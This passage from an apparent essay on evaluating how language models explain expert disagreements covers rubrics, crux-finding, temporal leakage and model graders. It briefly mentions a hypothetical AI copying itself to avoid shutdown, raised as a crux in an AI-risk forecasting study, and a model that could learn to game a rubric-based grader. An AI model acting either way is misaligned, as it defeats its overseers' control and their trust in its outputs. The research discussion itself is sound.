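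Using the majority view of three experts raises that limit. The majority would be right about 90% of the time, so a perfect model's kappa would be 0.79. This works only if the experts make different mistakes. The same limit applies to labels from models, and the two models that labelled BioDivergence reached a kappa of 0.20.

### Experts mark the explanation

The most direct test is to have experts from each side mark the explanation against a rubric, a list of things a good explanation should do. Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, built an early version for short answers about climate change. They put 300 questions, a third of them adapted from a list of climate myths, to seven models. Three raters from a pool of 32 people with degrees in climate-related subjects scored each answer on eight qualities, using a five-point scale.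 Anyone who gave a low score had to say what was wrong.

One of the eight criteria was how well the answer conveyed uncertainty. Raters could object that it didn't say how certain the science was, that it failed to mention agreement among scientists when this mattered, or that it left out contrary evidence. The raters agreed only moderately with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that can handle several raters and graded scales, ranged from 0.32 to 0.75 for the uncertainty scores, depending on which model had written the answers. It ranged from 0.33 to 0.65 for the objection that an answer had left out scientific agreement, and fell as low as −0.01 for the objection about missing uncertainty. Bulian and colleagues concluded that three raters were enough to compare models but not to judge a single answer. This finding is about the raters, so it is still relevant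 even though developers have long since replaced the models.

The researchers also checked whether Wikipedia passages supported each answer's main claims. Support had almost no correlation with the raters' scores, and one fully supported answer averaged 1.6 out of 5 for completeness. Checking a model's citations therefore can't replace a rubric, because an answer may leave out the best reason for the dispute.

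Later work uses a separate rubric for each question. *CLINB* (Chen Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025) uses questions that real users asked a climate chatbot. Senior climate scientists classed 29.2% of the questions as actively debated. Other experts compared pairs of answers and said which was better and why. A model then drafted a rubric from their comments, and the senior scientists corrected it. Some drafts were overconfident, which the researchers trace to the surplus of positive findings in journals. Overconfidence would be especially harmful in a rubric for a contested question, because answers would lose marks for reporting real doubt.

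When systematic reviews disagree, a rubric can include facts that anyone can look up. *Effectiveness of stop smoking interventions among adults*, a plan for comparing such reviews, says that they may conflict because of their rules for including studies or how they extracted data, judged bias, and combined or interpreted results. If two reviews used exactly the same studies, the researchers will look for differences in the later steps, such as one review using six-month results and the other using one-year results. In that case, an explanation that attributes the conflict to the inclusion rules is wrong, even if a rater finds it convincing.

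Most rubric items aren't that easy to check, so this test mainly rewards explanations that sound right to experts. If everyone in a field blames small samples when the real cause is a faulty instrument, the raters will mark down the correct explanation. Raters from opposing sides are less likely to share a mistake, and reporting their scores separately would show when only one side accepts an explanation.

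### Each side judges its own portrait

Researchers could check a model's explanation of a dispute by adapting the Turing test, in which a person exchanges messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) describes the test as a measure of whether a machine can stand in for a person without anyone noticing. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed an ideological version, in which someone writes as if they held their opponents' view and the opponents try to spot the impostor. For a scientific dispute, supporters of each theory would write a short case for it, the model would write one too, and other supporters of that theory would guess which was the model's.

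If the judges can't tell the model's statement from a person's, they will be right about half the time. With only 40 guesses, any score between about 35% and 65% is consistent with chance, so a trial that small would detect only the worst statements. Current models are also good at sounding human, so a pass may reflect style more than understanding. It would be more useful to ask the judges whether they would sign the model's statement and what they would add.

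A summary of one side's case can be accurate and still omit the argument that side puts first, so it matters to ask what should be added. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, brought together people who disagreed about the danger from AI. According to its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the two groups summarised each other's arguments well. But a reader who compared the summaries commented that the worried group's own list began with the point that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely, and that the sceptics' version left this point out.

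People in the minority may be the most likely to find something missing from a model's explanation. *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, describes an experiment in which AI wrote joint statements for discussion groups. Participants preferred the AI statements to human-written ones in 56% of cases and thought they presented the majority's position better, but the AI statements were no better at including the minority's position. An average approval rate can hide the minority's dissatisfaction. If 90 of 100 experts belong to the majority, and 90% of the majority but only 40% of the minority would sign their own side's statement, the overall rate is 85%. Evaluations should therefore report the lower of the two sides' rates, which is 40% in this example.

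A true explanation can also fail this test. A scientist paid by a tobacco company would have been unlikely to sign a statement that the company's money was prolonging the dispute. Passing the test also doesn't show that the model can accurately report how many experts hold each view. The test is therefore best for checking how a model describes each view, and a different test is needed to check whether it has identified the reason for the disagreement.

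### Naming the finding that would change minds

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind. If a model can correctly explain why experts disagree, it should also be able to name a crux and an answer to it that would bring them closer together. Researchers can then ask experts on each side how likely they think that answer is, and what they would believe if it were confirmed or ruled out.

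Suppose researcher A thinks there is an 80% chance that heavy phone use causes depression in teenagers, and researcher B puts it at 20%. The invented figures below show how two proposed experiments might affect their estimates.

| | A's view | B's view | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either experiment | 80% | 20% | 60 |
| Experiment 1 finds an effect | 90% | 60% | 30 |
| Experiment 1 finds none | 40% | 10% | 30 |
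| Experiment 2 finds an effect | 90% | 30% | 60 |
| Experiment 2 finds none | 70% | 10% | 60 |

Both experiments would change both researchers' minds, but only the first would reduce their disagreement, because A and B expect different results from it. A thinks experiment 1 has an 80% chance of finding an effect, while B thinks it has a 20% chance. Both give experiment 2 a 50% chance, so either result would move them in the same direction by the same amount. A good crux is usually a question on which the two sides make different predictions.

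The numbers also provide a check on the experts. The views A would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely A thinks that result is, should average to A's present view: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%. An expert whose figures don't add up this way hasn't thought the question through or has misunderstood it.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the best-known search for cruxes in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100, and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were all specialists. Staff at the project's funder and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended them. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events, and two were specialists. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical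 worried participant spent 31.

Hardly anyone changed their mind. The worried group's median estimate of the risk fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants didn't attribute even these changes to the arguments they had heard. The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would reduce the gap. One of the best was expected to close about 5% of it, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair.

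One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration. The worried group would be reassured if years passed without one. Otherwise, the groups found quite different questions most informative, with research on making AI safe mattering most to the worried group and the development of lethal technologies to the sceptics.

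Much of the disagreement was about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, of some severe harm from AI over the next thousand years. No discovery before 2030 could do much to settle what will happen in the 25th century, so the 5% figure doesn't mean the participants failed to understand their dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute also points out that if one question could easily resolve a large disagreement, people would probably disagree less already.

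A model's crux therefore shouldn't have to close most of the gap to pass. A fairer standard is the best crux that experts on the same dispute can find. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the study in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). The participants' forecasts are available in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, so anyone could compare a model's suggestions with theirs.

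Language models have already helped to identify the central disagreements in a psychology dispute by sorting the two camps' claims. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes the dispute, over why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. The models also drafted experiments, and researchers from the camps refined the designs and ran two of them. People overestimated the share even more when the same group was also a minority where they lived, and the camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged. Nobody ran the same process without a model, so the study can't show how much the models contributed.

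Experts may be wrong when they predict how their own views will change. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, heard from 29 scholars who had designed studies with their opponents. These scholars rarely gave up their original theory, though they often gained a more nuanced understanding of the problem. One remarked that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". The replies may make such projects look more successful than they are, because nobody who had abandoned one replied. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* warns that one or two joint experiments won't end a debate that has lasted a decade.

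Vague wording can also make a crux useless. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary couldn't tell how capable an AI system would have to be to count under one of its questions. Some disputes have no crux of this kind. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on AI risk, sorts the arguments into premises about definitions, facts, causes and morals. New findings bear mainly on the facts and causes, so a model's explanation of a dispute over definitions should state that no experiment would help.

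### Disputes that are now over

Researchers can also give a model only documents from before a dispute ended, ask why the experts still disagree, and compare its answer with what settled the dispute. For stomach ulcers, the documents might stop in 1986. A good answer would be that specialists couldn't tell whether a bacterium caused ulcers or merely lived in damaged stomachs, and that doctors could find out by killing the bacterium and seeing whether the ulcers came back. Marshall and Warren published such a trial in 1988.

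Any current model will have read about the trial and the Nobel Prize in its training text. Researchers who study forecasting have the same problem when they backtest a model, which means asking it to predict events that have already happened. They call it temporal leakage, and they have tried several remedies:

- **Instructions.** Telling a model to ignore what it learned later doesn't work, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models can't reliably tell which of their knowledge is too recent. That paper's own system breaks the model's reasoning into separate claims, dates each one and admits only those it can verify.
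- **Training.** *TEMPO* (2026) argues that a model doesn't have to forget later facts as long as it learns not to use them. It treats any leak as invalidating the whole answer.
- **Old models.** A model whose training ended before the dispute did can't know the result. But to be safe for every question it would have to be so old that it would reveal little about current models.
- **Recent disputes.** Researchers could use only disputes that ended after the model's training did, though there won't be many.

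None of these is fully convincing for explanations. A model trained on the finding that bacteria cause ulcers could build a case for it by selecting only supporting facts published before 1986, and every claim would pass a date check.

Comparing a model's scores on older and newer disputes won't reliably expose leakage either. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) found that even models that couldn't have seen the answers failed this check. Models know less about the period after their training, so their scores can drop for that period without any leak. After allowing for this, the researchers found no significant leakage at the dates they tested in five models that had looked suspect.

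Search tools and the choice of disputes can also reveal the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search limited to dates before 6 January 2021 that returned an article on how the US Electoral College works, which was relevant to the query only because of that day's events. Researchers who choose famous disputes will tend to choose ones in which the outsiders won, so a model could score well by always siding with outsiders. Including outsiders who lost, such as those who blamed thiomersal for autism, would correct for this.

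Even without leakage, a dispute may end for reasons other than those that caused it. The 1988 trial helped to persuade specialists that bacteria mattered, but some of them may have resisted the idea mainly because the acid theory had worked well for them. If a model had produced that explanation in 1986, it could have been right about the disagreement and still have failed to predict the trial.

### Changing the evidence

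If a model's explanation depends on the documents it has read, changing the relevant part of them should change the explanation. In the dispute over hormone therapy, for example, the women in the large trial had started treatment at older ages than the nurses who seemed to benefit. A model's explanation of the conflicting results would probably include this age difference. Researchers could then edit the trial report so that its participants were 52 on average instead of 63, and ask again. Age would no longer be a good explanation, so the new answer should give another, such as the better general health of women who choose to take hormones.

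Relevant edits can be compared with edits that shouldn't matter, such as renaming the hospital. If a model changes its explanation after 80% of the relevant edits and 10% of the irrelevant ones, its score is the difference, 70 percentage points. A model would score zero if it changed its explanation after every edit or after none. Hossain and colleagues ran a simpler version of this test when they edited the study details in BioDivergence.

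The test works better with obscure or invented studies, because a model may recognise a famous study and reasonably trust its memory over the edited text. The edits also have to change every mention of a detail. If a report gives the average age as 52 in one place and 63 in another, it only tests whether the model notices the contradiction. Passing shows that the model's explanation follows the documents, but a model could pass by naming the most noticeable difference between any two studies, whether or not it caused the dispute.

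### Can a model do the marking?

Expert time is expensive, so researchers often use a model to grade answers. Chen Huebscher and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare pairs of climate answers using the rubric for each question. It judged each pair six times, three times in each order, because models can favour whichever answer comes first.

The model grader ranked answers from GPT-5, which is now an old model, first. The human experts, mostly doctoral students and postdocs, ranked them last of the five sets they compared. The researchers gave 72 of the disputed comparisons to the senior scientists, whose overall ranking was closer to the grader's. The researchers suspect that the other experts had grown used to Gemini's style while helping to build the benchmark. That is plausible, but the senior scientists had also finalised the rubrics the grader used, so their agreement with it wasn't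 independent. Their ranking was also very uncertain because it was based on only 72 comparisons.

Removing the rubrics hardly changed the grader's ranking of the best answers, which suggests that a rubric helps most with answers like those its writers had seen. The grader also often rewarded statements that matched the rubric even when the answer gave no source. A model trained with such a grader could learn to mention every likely reason for a dispute without finding out which one applies.

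The models that Mishra and colleagues used as judges agreed with people less than the people agreed with one another about whether an answer suits the type of conflict. A grader's agreement with experts should be measured on the kind of question it will mark, because a grader could agree well with experts on vaccines and badly on superconductors, and a combined figure would not show the difference.

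Having a model help human raters is a compromise between relying on either alone. Bulian and colleagues wrote 30 answers that each contained a known flaw. A majority of the three raters spotted 60% of the flaws unaided and 77% when they also saw a model's criticisms. But such help doesn't always improve on people working alone. When teams assessed whether social-science findings were reproducible, AI-assisted teams outperformed AI-led teams but not human-only teams (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026).

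A model grader is most useful for checking items with a definite answer, such as whether an explanation mentions that one trial's participants were older. It is least reliable for judging whether the age difference really explains the dispute, because the grader and the model it grades may have learned the same mistaken account.

### A small study that combines the tests

The design below uses 60 questions, 20 of each type, so that a model can't score well by calling every question contested or every question settled.

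| Type of question | Example | Error to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Contested | What makes copper-oxide ceramics superconduct? | Presenting one mechanism as established |
| Settled, with loud dissent | Do vaccines cause autism? | Presenting a live scientific debate |
| Apparent conflict | Is the bus faster than driving? | Presenting rival camps |

1. Researchers confirm each question's type with surveys or a panel of relevant experts, and drop any question whose type the experts can't agree on.
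2. The model answers each question as it would for an ordinary user, working from a fixed set of documents. It then explains why the sources or experts differ, states each side's case and names the finding that would most reduce the disagreement.
3. Six experts mark each explanation against a rubric. On contested questions, three come from each side, and they also say whether they would sign the statement of their own view and how the proposed finding would affect them.
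4. The same experts mark two other explanations without knowing where any of the three came from. A colleague wrote one, and the other contains a planted error.
5. Researchers make one relevant and one irrelevant change to the documents and ask the model again.
6. Ten past disputes form a separate set, with their own score, because leakage makes the results harder to trust.

The right answer to some of the tests depends on the type of dispute. When a model is asked for the crux of a settled question, a good answer is that no single study is likely to change experts' minds. For an apparent conflict, the test could edit out the difference that made the claims compatible. If both pages about the bus were edited to describe the same route at the same hour, the model should report a real contradiction.

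The first score measures whether the model recognises real disputes. Forty of the 60 questions have no dispute, so a model that never reported one would be right two thirds of the time. To avoid rewarding this, the study would average the rate at which the model reports a dispute that doesn't exist and the rate at which it misses a real one.

| Model | Invents a controversy | Misses a controversy | Errors in all 60 | Averaged error |
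|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reports a dispute | 40 of 40 | 0 of 20 | 67% | 50% |
| Never reports a dispute | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 | 33% | 50% |
| Cautious model | 12 of 40 | 0 of 20 | 20% | 15% |
| Confident model | 4 of 40 | 8 of 20 | 20% | 25% |

The last two models make 12 mistakes each, but the confident one misses 40% of the real disputes. Giving the two error rates equal weight is a value judgement, as Rudner would have said. Someone who thinks false doubt about vaccines does more harm than false certainty about superconductors could give false doubt more weight, as long as they chose the weights before seeing the results.

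The explanations are scored separately, and only where the model recognised the type of question, because a good explanation of a controversy that doesn't exist should get no credit. The colleagues' explanations provide the standard. If experts accept 70% of those and 65% of the model's, the model is doing about as well as a specialist. The planted errors test how carefully the experts check. If they accept most of the flawed explanations, their approval of the model's doesn't mean much.

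Six experts for each of 60 questions would require 360 half-hour sittings, or 180 hours in total. With only 20 contested questions, a miss rate of 40% would have a margin of error of about 21 points. A study of this size could distinguish a good model from a poor one, but would need several times as many questions to rank two similar models.
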